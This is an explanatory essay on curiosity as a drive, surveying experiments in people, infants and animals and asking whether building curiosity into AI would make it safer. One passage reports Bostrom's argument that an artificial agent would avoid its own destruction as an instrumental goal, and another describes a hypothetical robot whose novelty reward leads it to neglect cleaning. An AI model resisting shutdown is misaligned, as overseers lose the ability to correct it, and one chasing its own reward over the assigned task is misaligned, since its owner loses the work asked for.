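# Curiosity as a drive: how it arises in people, and whether building it into AI would make AI safer

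## What does it mean to call curiosity a drive?

Curiosity is the desire to know or understand something. People act on it even when the knowledge brings no evident reward. Psychologists have often compared it to hunger and thirst and called it a drive. Some AI researchers and developers want to give machines the same kind of drive because they expect it to make the machines more intelligent, more self-aware or safer.

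*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) reports three experiments with trivia questions such as "Which is the hottest planet in the solar system?" In one of them, 86 American adults saw the first letter of each answer and rated their curiosity from 1 to 7. They then chose between skipping the question and pressing the K key repeatedly to see the answer, 15 times for some questions and 60 for others. Nothing they did afterwards depended on knowing the answers, and skipping would probably have ended the experiment sooner. But nobody skipped all 20 questions, and on average people worked for about nine of the answers. They did so for 83% of the questions they had rated 7 and 5% of those they had rated 1.

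A drive is an internal state that pushes an agent (a person, an animal, or a machine that acts) toward a kind of activity, whether or not that activity serves the agent's other goals. Hunger is the standard example. The psychologist Clark Hull traced behaviour mainly to biological needs in a 1943 theory. According to the review *Systematic Curiosity as an Integrative Tool for Human Flourishing*, early research on curiosity followed the same pattern, with certain stimuli arousing a state that then sets off a search for information. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they notice a gap in their knowledge. In an interview for the Nautilus article *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know*, he put the drive to learn on the same level as the drives to eat, drink and reproduce.

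Experiments can test the comparison with hunger. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) showed 32 people films of magic tricks, each followed by a wheel of fortune showing the odds of a gamble. Those who chose to gamble might learn how the trick worked if they won, but could expect an electric shock, which had been demonstrated beforehand, if they lost. In other trials the participants, who had not eaten for a while, could gamble for food. The more curious people were about a trick, the more readily they risked a shock, and curiosity affected these choices about as strongly as appetite affected the gambles for food. In a follow-up with 29 people, curiosity had no detectable effect on their estimates of the odds, so it seems they judged the risk correctly and took it anyway. However, among 61 people who did similar tasks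 in a brain scanner, appetite affected choices more strongly than curiosity did.

### Drives and goals

A drive is different from a goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. For example, a student may press the K key 60 times to learn a fact about Venus because she wants to pass an astronomy exam. Learning the fact is an instrumental goal for her, so if the exam were cancelled, she would have no reason to keep pressing.

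The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses survival as an example. Humans seem to place some final value on staying alive. An artificial agent might place none on it and still avoid its own destruction under a wide range of conditions, because it can do little to achieve what it was built for once it no longer exists.

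Writers on AI safety also use the word "drive" in another sense, which causes much confusion. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used it for tendencies that will be present in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that most goals require physical and computational resources, so a rational system will develop subgoals of getting and keeping them. Omohundro called these subgoals drives because they appear in so many different systems. Bostrom accepted the idea but objected to the name, because a psychological drive is a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Filing a tax return, for example, is a useful step toward many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. It is clearer to call the tendencies Omohundro described instrumental goals.

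### Three things called curiosity

There is no agreed definition of curiosity. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, report that many psychologists keep the word for information-seeking that a person does for its own sake. They themselves prefer a looser formula, "a drive state for information", which takes in almost any reason for wanting to know. That may suit a young science, but arguments about machines need finer distinctions, between

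- curious behaviour, which is noticing what one does not know and acting to find out, whatever the motive;
- a curiosity drive, which is an internal state that pushes an agent toward finding out;
- valuing knowledge for its own sake, which is having knowledge as a final goal.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares separates much the same three in his post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. Each can occur alone, but in everyday life they mostly occur together, so it is easy to take one as proof of the others.

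Curious behaviour is common even without a drive behind it. Kidd and Hayden describe someone who pays a small price to learn how a gamble will turn out before deciding whether to take it. Suppose the gamble wins or loses $10 with equal odds. Someone who decides without knowing the outcome gains nothing on average. Someone who sees the outcome first takes the gamble only when it wins, and so gains $10 half the time, or $5 on average. That $5 is the value of the information, or how much knowing something before acting is expected to help a person reach their goals. An agent that cares only about money will pay any price below $5 for it. Checking the news for an accident on the way to work is the same kind of search. *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour* contrasts it with reading about a celebrity's love life, which guides no particular later action.

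A person can feel a drive to know something without valuing the knowledge or acting to get it. A gambler who has just cashed in may ache to know how much more she could have won, even though she expects the answer to hurt, sees no value in having it, and walks away without asking. Many people in her position do ask. In *The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity*, FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama (2019) tested 150 people over five experiments with a game in which players decide how far to inflate a balloon for money before it bursts. Players were willing to pay to find out what they could have won, although the information was of little use and left them with regret. This shows that people can be drawn to information that makes them feel worse, though their regret doesn't prove that they placed no value on it. Loewenstein likewise considered it characteristic of curiosity that satisfying it tends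 to disappoint.

There is also evidence that people hold back from acting on their curiosity. Liquin's participants declined to work for the answer in 17% of the trials in which they had rated their curiosity 7. Across her experiments, requiring more effort made people less likely to seek an answer but had almost no effect on how curious they said they were. Liquin allows that people may not have accurate access to their own curiosity. If their reports are accurate, though, the drive stays constant while the behaviour varies with the effort required. Conversely, when the task was a word-search puzzle, people attempted it in 57% of the trials in which they had given their curiosity the lowest possible rating, probably because puzzles are fun.

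Valuing knowledge without the drive is harder to observe in a laboratory, but it is easy to imagine. Kidd and Hayden note that a loss of curiosity is a symptom of depression. A deeply depressed astronomer might stop reading journals, feel no curiosity about any question, and do nothing to find anything out herself. She might still believe that it is good in itself for people to understand how galaxies form, and leave her savings to an observatory whose results she will not live to see. Knowledge would then be one of her final goals, even though she feels no drive to seek it.

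An observer often cannot tell from behaviour alone what motivates it. A monkey will perform a colour-discrimination task when its only reward is a look at its surroundings. It may be curious for its own sake, or, as Kidd and Hayden point out, it may expect to learn something useful from the view, and it cannot tell us which. A computer program that explores a maze raises the same difficulty. A chatbot that asks questions adds another, because it can write fluently about being curious whether or not what it writes is accurate.

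### How machines learn

Much of the work on curious machines uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent is whatever is learning to act. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect over time. Researchers commonly write that total as

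r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now can therefore still be worth taking if it opens the way to rewards later, and exploration is often of this kind. The word "reward" misleads some readers. It is a signal for adjusting the policy, and it need not be anything the agent enjoys or even represents.

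The designers of a cleaning robot might give it 1 point for each patch of dirt it picks up. These points are extrinsic reward, the learning signal for doing the assigned task. The robot may also have a world model, the part of an agent that predicts what its surroundings will do, including in response to its own actions. In a flat the robot has never been in, the model might predict open floor beyond a doorway, and the robot then runs into a step. The difference between what the agent expected to observe and what it observed is its prediction error, and the model learns by reducing this error.

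Designers can turn that error into a reward as well. An intrinsic reward is a learning signal computed from the agent's own state, such as its surprise or its learning progress (the rate at which its prediction error falls). A simple scheme adds the two kinds together:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how much novelty is worth. Suppose an unfamiliar cupboard produces a surprise of 1. With β at 0.2, looking into the cupboard earns 0.2 points, which is more than the robot gets for rolling along a clean, familiar corridor but less than the 1 point it gets for picking up dirt. Training then favours exploring when there is nothing to clean. With β at 2, the cupboard earns twice as much as the dirt, and training favours a robot that leaves the floor dirty while there are cupboards left to open. This bonus is the nearest thing in engineering to a drive that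 pushes an agent regardless of its other goals, but it is part of the training signal. If the designers switch the signal off when training ends, the robot keeps a policy with exploratory habits, and whether it also has a drive of its own is a separate question.

A survival drive could work similarly, by rewarding homeostasis, which means keeping internal quantities near a set point. The robot would regulate its battery charge, while an animal might regulate its temperature or blood sugar. To predict its battery charge, the robot would also need at least a crude self-model, the part of an agent that represents or predicts the agent itself.

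Large language models, the best-known AI systems today, start out differently. A large language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical values, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers adjust these values to improve the model's predictions of each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The model is given this text and takes no action to find out more. The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training that shapes how the model behaves, for instance by using examples of good answers. It often includes reinforcement learning, in which the language model is the policy, the text it writes is the action, and the reward comes from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program runs. Developers can then connect the model to tools such as a search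 engine, so that it can look things up.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, without harming others. It is separate from ability. The robot with β at 2 is misaligned even if it explores very well, because its owner wanted clean floors.

### The claims about curious machines

Three claims run through the debate over whether to build such drives into AI.

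1. Curiosity and survival drives produce intelligence and self-awareness. The idea is that a mind becomes capable because something pushes it to learn and to stay alive, and that it comes to represent itself along the way. "Self-awareness" can mean as little as an accurate self-model or as much as conscious experience, and the claim is far bolder in the second sense.

2. Developers can engineer these drives. A machine that explores, a machine with an internal state that pushes it to explore, and a machine that has knowledge as a final goal would be three different achievements, and a demonstration of one is not a demonstration of the rest.

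3. A curious AI would be a safe one. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has proposed a maximally curious AI on these grounds. The claim concerns what such a system would pursue when nobody is directing it, so it requires a lasting drive toward knowledge or a final goal of having it. Skill at finding things out is not enough, since an agent can put that skill to work for almost any goal.

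## How does curiosity arise in people?

Psychologists broadly agree that people become curious when they are uncertain about something. They disagree about which uncertainties make people curious and whether a person must also expect to learn something. Three accounts have guided most of the research.

The oldest explanation is arousal theory, which the psychologist Daniel Berlyne set out in *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960). In this theory, new, surprising or ambiguous things create a conflict because they suggest interpretations that cannot all be right. The conflict raises a person's arousal (how alert and keyed up they are), and they explore to bring it back to a comfortable level. Someone who sees a photograph of a fish with human-looking teeth may stare at it, suspect a fake, and relax on reading that the sheepshead really does have teeth like that. People also dislike too little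 stimulation, so they should prefer moderately puzzling things to dull or baffling ones.

Loewenstein's information-gap theory describes curiosity as deprivation, arising from a gap between what a person knows and what they want to know. *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2009), which Loewenstein co-authored, restates the theory. A little knowledge widens the gap, because the wish to know grows faster than the knowledge does. Someone who has never heard of a murder trial does not wonder about the verdict, but after following the trial for a week they wonder a great deal, until the jury announces it.

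In the third account, curiosity depends on learning progress, so people are drawn to whatever they are quickly getting better at predicting. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed the idea for robots that choose what to practise, and the neuroscientist Jacqueline Gottlieb helped bring it into the study of people. Suppose someone spends an evening on three pastimes. At noughts and crosses, she predicts her opponent's moves almost perfectly from the start. At roulette, she guesses the wrong number 97% of the time and never improves. When she tries to name birds from their songs, her errors fall from 60% to 40%. If curiosity follows learning progress, the birdsong should hold her attention, even though roulette is less predictable.

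The accounts make different predictions about questions that nobody can ever answer, such as what the first person to reach Australia was thinking about on the way. On the learning-progress account, a person who understands that no progress is possible should lose interest. On the information-gap theory in its simplest form, they could stay curious for years, because the gap in their knowledge remains. Arousal theory makes no single prediction, because the conflict remains but the person can also lower their arousal by thinking about something else.

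### Half-known answers

Kang and colleagues tested the information-gap theory with 19 students at the California Institute of Technology. The students read 40 trivia questions, silently guessed each answer, and rated both their curiosity and their confidence that the guess was right. If P is that confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, then P(1 − P) measures the student's uncertainty. It is zero for someone who is sure of being wrong or sure of being right, and highest for someone who thinks the odds are even. The curve that best fitted the ratings was

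curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

where zero stands for a student's average curiosity and the unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely that student's ratings varied. With no confidence at all, curiosity was about half a unit below average. At even odds it was half a unit above, and with complete confidence it fell to nearly a unit below. Individual students differed little in this respect: for three quarters of them, curiosity peaked at a confidence between 45% and 55%. Uncertainty still explained only about a fifth of the variation in the ratings, so a good deal depended on something else, presumably including what the question was about.

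Several later studies have also found that curiosity peaks at moderate confidence. The information-gap theory predicts this, but the finding does little to rule out the other two accounts. Berlyne expected people to prefer a middling level of puzzlement, and a supporter of learning progress can reply that people learn fastest about things they already half understand. Nor does the finding show that moderate confidence causes curiosity. The experimenters did not set the students' confidence, and a football fan may be both half-sure of an answer about football and curious about it because she loves the game. *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* (2019) addresses this problem more directly. It reports that having people generate a prediction stimulates their curiosity, which suggests that committing to a guess can help to produce the feeling.

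The last of Liquin's three experiments on effort is the most relevant recent test of whether people must expect to learn in order to be curious. To see the answer to a trivia question, 163 students had to find a word hidden in a grid of letters within nine seconds. Before some questions they read that over 70% of earlier participants had solved the puzzle, and before others that fewer than 30% had. The students solved 95% of the easy puzzles they attempted and 42% of the hard ones. Yet among those who had to attempt every puzzle, average curiosity was almost the same before an easy puzzle (4.18 out of 7) as before a hard one (4.17).

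If curiosity tracked the learning a person expects to do, the hard puzzles should have reduced it. Liquin tentatively suggests that it tracks an idealised version of learning, which is what the person would learn if the answer arrived. This still links curiosity to learning, but it removes much of the difference between the learning-progress account and a theory of gaps. A single trivia answer is also a poor test of learning progress, because nobody gradually gets better at knowing it. The puzzles were unrelated to the questions, so struggling with a grid of letters gave participants no evidence about their grasp of geography, whereas a student who struggles with organic chemistry may conclude that she is learning slowly. And because a 42% chance of success is far from hopeless, the experiment doesn't show whether people stay curious about questions they have no chance of answering.

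### Choosing what to learn

Babies cannot rate their curiosity, so researchers measure where and for how long they look. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed seven- and eight-month-old infants sequences of objects appearing on a screen and calculated how predictable each event was from the ones before it. The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. This resembles the trivia result and could have the same explanations.

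In *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (2020), Poli and colleagues separated how surprising an event was from how much an ideal observer could learn from it. The two can differ because a random event can be surprising without being informative. Eight-month-olds tended to keep watching a sequence while they could still learn from it and to look away when they could not. This behavior is closer to seeking learning progress than to simply preferring moderately surprising events.

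In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015), Stahl and Feigenson studied what infants do after a surprise. Some 11-month-olds saw a toy car apparently pass through a solid wall, and others saw one apparently hover in the air. When given the car to play with, the infants who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it hover tended to drop it. Because the experimenters decided which event each infant saw, they could conclude that the surprise caused the difference in exploration. The infants' exploration also suited what they had seen, since banging an object is a sensible way to find out whether it is solid.

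Other animals also explore without an obvious reward. Kesner, Calva and Ikemoto (2022), in *Seeking motivation and reward*, review experiments in which rats wandered through a maze containing no food. When the experimenters later put food in it, the rats found their way efficiently, so they must have learned the layout earlier. Rats also learn to press a lever that only switches on a light briefly, and they lose interest as the light becomes familiar. Kesner and colleagues propose that errors in predicting the environment make an animal seek more information, and that moderate errors have the strongest effect. They point to a similar pattern in music, where listeners get little from chords very easy or very hard to predict. But repeated exposure can make something complex more attractive. Learning progress explains this well, because the listener begins to follow a piece that made no sense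 at first.

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten and colleagues let adults move freely between four learning games of different difficulty, one of which was random and so impossible to master. They then compared mathematical models of people's choices. The best models included both a player's success rate, which helped to explain why people avoided easy games, and the player's recent progress. This is good evidence that people's choices follow their progress, but weaker evidence that progress causes the choices, because the experimenters did not assign it. A player might have concentrated harder on a game, improved faster and stayed longer because they found that game more appealing.

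Researchers still disagree about whether learning progress can account for the other triggers of curiosity. Some think it can, while others, including Liquin, have argued that several triggers each have their own influence. The evidence favours the second view. Learning progress best explains curiosity about activities that continue for some time and in which a person can improve, while the information-gap theory best explains curiosity about single questions. Arousal theory was right that moderately puzzling things appeal to people, but it is hard to test because arousal also rises with fear and excitement. When Kang and colleagues repeated their trivia task with 16 new students, the students' pupils widened in the second or two before an answer they were curious about. Widened pupils are a sign of arousal, but they don't show what caused it.

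### Is information a reward?

Many neuroscientists think the brain treats information as it treats food or money. Kang and colleagues scanned their first group of students during the trivia task with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Questions that aroused more curiosity produced more activity in the left caudate. This is part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that also becomes active when people expect a reward. The researchers concluded that curiosity is the anticipation of rewarding information. In further tests, 30 other students had to either use scarce tokens or wait to see answers, and they did so more readily when they were more curious.

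The scans alone cannot establish that conclusion. The caudate has several functions, so its activity does not prove that a student was expecting a reward. The same scans showed no difference in the nucleus accumbens, another part of the striatum closely tied to reward. Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath did find a difference there in *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit* (2014). They also found more activity in the midbrain, which contains many of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning. The review *Curiosity in childhood and adolescence* describes activity in this lower part of the striatum as a consistent result in humans. But *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* (2026) reports that, in an analysis planned in advance, activity in the nucleus accumbens did not vary with children's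 curiosity. Neither did activity in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. Children's brains may work differently, or the effect may be less reliable than the adult studies suggest.

Curiosity's link with memory is stronger, at least for the answers a person wants to know. Twelve of the 16 students in Kang and colleagues' second group came back 11 to 16 days later for a surprise test, with 25 cents for each correct answer. Where they had guessed wrong the first time, they remembered the right answer better if they had been curious about it. The difference between the questions they were most and least curious about was 1.11 standard deviations, which is large, although the group was small.

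Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath found that curiosity can also improve memory for unrelated things. While people waited for the answer to a question, the experimenters showed them an unrelated face. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* reports that people remembered more of the faces they saw while curious, and that this effect was associated with activity in the midbrain and hippocampus.

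Later work has narrowed this claim. *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory* (2021) found that the benefit for faces depended on when they appeared after the question. A model that included this timing explained only about 7% of the variation in the benefit. In *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts*, Keller, Salvi and colleagues (2024), a team that also included Gruber, report the opposite effect for facts of the kind taught in school, possibly because an unrelated fact competes with the awaited answer for attention in a way that a face does not. Teachers therefore probably can't rely on students' curiosity about one fact to help them remember an unrelated one presented while they wait for the answer.

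Curiosity also differs from the desire for other rewards in a way that brain scans do not show. People who enjoy a bar of chocolate will probably want another one tomorrow, but once they have learned which planet is the hottest, they do not want to be told again. Gruber and Ranganath (2019) make this point in *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory*, and add that offering people a reward can undermine their curiosity and its benefit to memory.

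### Monkeys, good news and dopamine

Recording from single neurons in monkeys gives a closer view of dopamine than a scanner does. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (2009), Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka offered two thirsty monkeys a choice between two targets. One target led to a symbol showing whether the next drink of water would be large or small, and the other led to a symbol that meant nothing. The drink came a few seconds later either way, and the choice had no effect on its size. Both monkeys came to prefer the informative target. The dopamine neurons that responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information. In other experiments that Gruber and Ranganath review, monkeys and people gave up part of a reward to get this kind of information early.

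The review *To know or not to know?* (2024) discusses one interpretation, that the monkeys wanted to know for its own sake, much as a curious person does. Another is that they enjoyed looking forward to the drink. *The value of what's to come* develops this second idea for people. Learning early that something good is coming gives a person longer to savour it. Someone who checks the forecast every morning for a week before a holiday, for example, may do so mainly because they enjoy picturing the beach. The paper also identifies a network of brain regions, including the dopamine-producing midbrain, that tracks the value of the anticipation.

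People's reactions to bad news help to separate curiosity from the wish to savour good news. Someone who simply wants to know should want bad news as well as good, while someone who only wants to savour good news has a reason to avoid the bad. People usually fall between the two. Investors, for example, look at their portfolios more often when they expect to have made money.

In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020) tested dopamine's role by giving people either L-DOPA, a drug that enhances dopamine function, or a placebo. They analysed results from 232 people, half in each group, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. Participants invested in two of five imaginary companies, then watched a chart of the whole market rise or fall. After each movement, they could bid up to 99 pence to see, or to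 avoid seeing, what their own shares were worth. The information was useless because they could not change their investments.

People on L-DOPA did not buy more information than people on the placebo, which suggests that dopamine does not simply set how much people want it. Out of 200 rounds, people on L-DOPA paid to see the value in about 73 and people on the placebo in about 71, and both groups paid to avoid it in about 28. The groups differed in how they responded to good and bad news. People on the placebo bid more for information when the market was rising than when it was falling, while people on L-DOPA showed no clear preference of this kind. This difference came entirely from losses. People on L-DOPA bid more as the likely loss grew, and people on the placebo did not.

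Vellani and colleagues' proposed explanation is that when people expect bad news, a dip in dopamine may signal how unpleasant it will be to hear, and L-DOPA may blur that dip, so that they are less put off. They did not measure how bad people expected to feel, so this remains a hypothesis. The difference between the groups was also modest, so the experiment needs repeating, and it concerned news about money, which may work differently from trivia. Still, the result is evidence against the simple view that information is just another reward and that dopamine reflects how much a person wants it. Kesner and colleagues favour a looser role for dopamine, in which short bursts of it mark a stimulus as potentially important, whether or not it is rewarding. They note that animals will work to have certain parts of their brains stimulated electrically. Early researchers thought the animals found this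 pleasurable, but the stimulation also makes them move forward and sniff about, as if they were looking for something.

Few experiments in this field manipulate dopamine, and researchers sometimes use causal language without such evidence. Eschmann, Pereira and colleagues (2022) did so in the title of *Curiosity and mesolimbic functional connectivity drive information seeking in real life*. They asked 28 students, 26 of them women, how they had followed the news about Covid-19 in the first month of lockdown. Students who scored higher on a curiosity questionnaire had looked for news more often, though not for longer or in more detail. So had those with a stronger connection between the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens, as measured at rest up to 15 months earlier. The scans came first, so the news-seeking cannot have produced the connection. But "predict" would have been a better verb than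 "drive", because something else about these students could have produced both, and the curiosity scores in the analysis came from the same survey as the students' memories of their news habits.

### Curiosity or anxiety

A gap in knowledge can also frighten people. Gruber and Ranganath try to explain when this happens with their PACE framework, which describes a cycle of four steps: prediction, appraisal, curiosity and exploration.

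1. Something goes against a prediction. A person may find the furniture rearranged in a familiar room, or discover that they know less about a subject than they thought. The framework links surprises in the surroundings to the hippocampus, and gaps in knowledge to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to conflict.
2. The person appraises the uncertainty. They judge whether it is a threat and, if not, whether they have the skills and resources to resolve it. Gruber and Ranganath assign this step to the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front and side of the brain.
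3. If the appraisal is favourable, the person becomes curious, and the prefrontal cortex prompts the midbrain to release dopamine.
4. The person explores by looking, asking or searching. They pay closer attention to what they find, and the dopamine helps the hippocampus to keep it in memory. The cycle ends when the answer closes the gap, unless the answer is itself a surprise and starts another one.

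Whether a person becomes curious or anxious depends on how they appraise the situation. Gruber and Ranganath give the example of a loud bang in an unfamiliar neighbourhood. Someone who takes it for a champagne cork may go to see who is celebrating, while someone who takes it for a gunshot will hurry somewhere safe. A student who gets stuck on her homework may become curious if she thinks about how useful the missing knowledge will be in a test. If she takes being stuck as proof that she is stupid, she may become anxious and put the work off.

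Some behavioural evidence supports this. People who generally believe they can understand new things also tend to be more curious, and in a series of experiments, those who felt better able to cope showed more interest in complex new inventions. But these are largely differences between people, so confidence in one's understanding could encourage curiosity, or years of curiosity could just as well build that confidence.

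The brain evidence for the appraisal step is weaker. Several studies found more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex when people were more curious, but that region takes part in many kinds of thinking and control. One trivia study found a smaller increase there when the surrounding information was highly surprising, which Gruber and Ranganath acknowledge may conflict with their framework. They present the framework as a set of arguments and speculations for others to test.

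Liquin's puzzles also raise a difficulty for PACE. If people become curious only when they think they can resolve an uncertainty, we might expect a much lower chance of seeing the answer to reduce their curiosity, but it did not. A defender of PACE could reply that the students never doubted they would understand the answer if they saw it, and that the puzzles were not threatening. That seems reasonable, but then "being able to cope" has to mean being able to understand the answer, rather than being likely to see it.

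### Boredom

Boredom also makes people look for information, so an observer can easily mistake it for curiosity. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, give the example of a patient in a crowded waiting room who idly turns the pages of a magazine after noticing a headline on the cover. She may be curious about the story, or she may just want relief from boredom.

They compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. Hungry people need food of some kind, while appetite is a desire for a particular dish. Similarly, boredom makes people want to leave a situation that offers too little information, without drawing them to anything in particular. Curiosity draws them to something specific. Bored people are unhappy, their attention drifts and time seems to pass slowly, whereas curious people concentrate and time seems to pass quickly. Both can be restless, but bored people often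 feel empty as well as agitated.

Seiler and Dan infer that nobody can be bored and curious at the same time, partly because boredom is unpleasant and curiosity pleasant. But curiosity is not always pleasant. The questionnaire that Eschmann and colleagues used has one set of items about the joy of exploring and another about the frustration of not knowing, including being unable to rest without an answer. Boredom and curiosity differ more clearly in what relieves them. Any decent magazine will help the waiting patient if she is bored, but a different magazine won't help if she is curious about the headline.

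Boredom and curiosity can both be lasting traits in the same person. Some questionnaire studies have found that people who are easily bored tend to be less curious, with correlations down to about −0.3, and others that they tend to be more curious, with correlations up to about 0.5. A person who soon tires of the familiar may often feel bored in a dull job and often feel curious in an interesting one. Seiler and Dan recommend asking people how bored and how curious they are, as well as watching what they do, to find out which state prompted a particular search.

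## Why would evolution build in a drive to know, and would a machine need one?

An agent can also search for information without being curious or bored, because it expects the search to help it reach another goal. For example, a forager might want only to eat as many berries as possible. Her usual patch yields 5 berries a day. A nearby patch she has never tried yields either 0 berries every day or 8 every day, with equal odds. She can visit only one patch a day.

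On the day she tries the new patch she can expect 4 berries on average, which is 1 fewer than usual. If the patch is empty, she goes back to the old one and loses nothing more. If it yields 8, she gets 3 extra berries on every later day. Because the odds are even, this is worth 1.5 berries on average for each later day. With n days left, including today, trying the new patch gains her

1.5 × (n − 1) − 1

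berries. With one day left she would lose a berry on average, so she should stay where she is. With two days left she gains half a berry, and with ten days left she gains 12.5. She explores when she has time to use what she finds, and she never has to care about the new patch for its own sake.

### Why animals have a drive

The calculation is easy because the example supplies all the numbers. A real animal doesn't know the odds, how many days it has left, or whether the yields will change. It also can't foresee a use for much of what it learns by exploring. A young rat exploring an empty tunnel can't know that it will one day need the tunnel to escape a cat.

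A drive removes the need for this calculation by making exploration attractive now. Suppose the forager cannot think beyond today, but trying something new is worth as much to her as 2 berries. She compares 4 + 2 with 5 and goes to the new patch. With ten days left this is the right choice, and she makes it without knowing how long she will live. On her last day she makes the same choice and loses a berry on average. If novelty were worth less than 1 berry to her, she would never try the new patch. The drive is a rule of thumb that works for most of her life but is sometimes wasteful. It may have been wasteful for the people who paid to find out what they could have won in the balloon game.

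Most of the evidence suggests that evolution built in the motivation to explore, rather than animals learning to like it because it has led them to food before. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) review this evidence in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Things that animals like only because they predict food lose their appeal when food stops following them, but the chance to explore keeps its appeal. Children also start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that it brings rewards.

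### Searching for the best reward

Singh and colleagues also simulated how this could happen. They distinguished an agent's fitness, which is how well it does over its whole life, from the reward that trains it. Their method was to try out many reward functions (rules for giving reward), let an agent live and learn under each one, and measure its fitness at the end. The best reward function is the one that maximises

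the average of F(h)

where h is the history of one agent's life, F(h) is its fitness, and the average covers all the environments in which the agent might find itself. Rewarding fitness directly is one of the candidates, so the best function can never do worse than that. The experiments tested whether a different reward could do better.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate at the next step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on whether each box was open. When the agent lived for 10,000 steps, the best function gave a reward of up to 0.7 for having just eaten and 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened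 a box while hungry. It gave a small penalty for every other hungry state.

The benefit of this is clearest in a harsher version of the experiment, in which agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. An agent rewarded mainly for eating has little to learn from during that time. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent lost 0.05 reward per step but only 0.01 when a box had just come open, so it practised opening boxes. When food appeared, it already knew the way to both boxes. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents ate less because they did not stop to eat.

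The second experiment is closer to curiosity. A worm lay at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent could not see it without going there. Once the agent had eaten the worm, another appeared in one of the other two corridors. The reward could combine a payment for eating with a novelty bonus of

1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus is 0 for something it did one step ago and 0.9 for something it last did ten steps ago. The best reward function put nearly seven times as much weight on this bonus as on eating. Over 10,000 steps, agents with that reward ate 409 worms on average. Agents that moved at random ate 61, and agents rewarded only for eating ate about one.

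The agents rewarded only for eating did so badly because they had a poor world model. It based its predictions only on what they could observe at the moment, so it kept predicting food in places where they had found it before. The novelty bonus did not correct this mistake, but it made staying put less rewarding than moving on.

A better reasoner would not need that push. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ran the same task for longer and added an agent that kept track of which corridors it had searched since its last meal. Without a novelty bonus, this agent ate 0.115 worms per step, against 0.075 for the agent with the best bonus. In another version, the agents could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The bonus helped agents with some ability to plan, sometimes as much as two or more extra steps of planning would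 have. But it gave no advantage to agents that could plan eight steps ahead, the most the task ever required.

In these experiments, the drive makes up for what an agent cannot work out. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. A creature that fully understood the world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible, but one with an imperfect understanding does better if it also wants things like food and sex. Singh and colleagues conclude that curiosity and hunger differ only in degree, since both help reproduction indirectly, curiosity less directly than hunger.

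These experiments show that a drive to explore can raise fitness, but not that evolution would have produced one. The researchers chose what the reward could depend on, and they included the novelty bonus because they expected exploration to help. The bonus also rewards the agent for doing something it has not done lately, whether or not it learns anything, which is very different from valuing knowledge.

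### Childhood

If exploration is most useful early in life, the drive should be strongest then. The psychologist Alison Gopnik develops this idea in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020). She argues that humans' long, protected childhood allows broad exploration before people have to concentrate on getting things done. Children explore their surroundings and also try out a wider range of hypotheses, and in some studies they are more exploratory than adults.

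This would make sense for two reasons that follow from the forager's sum. A child has more days left to use a discovery. And if her parents feed her anyway, she loses nothing by wasting a day, so exploring is worthwhile even when the possible gain is small. *The role of exploration and exploitation in primate communication* adds that a strong tendency to explore is especially useful to long-lived animals whose environments allow many ways of behaving, as human environments do.

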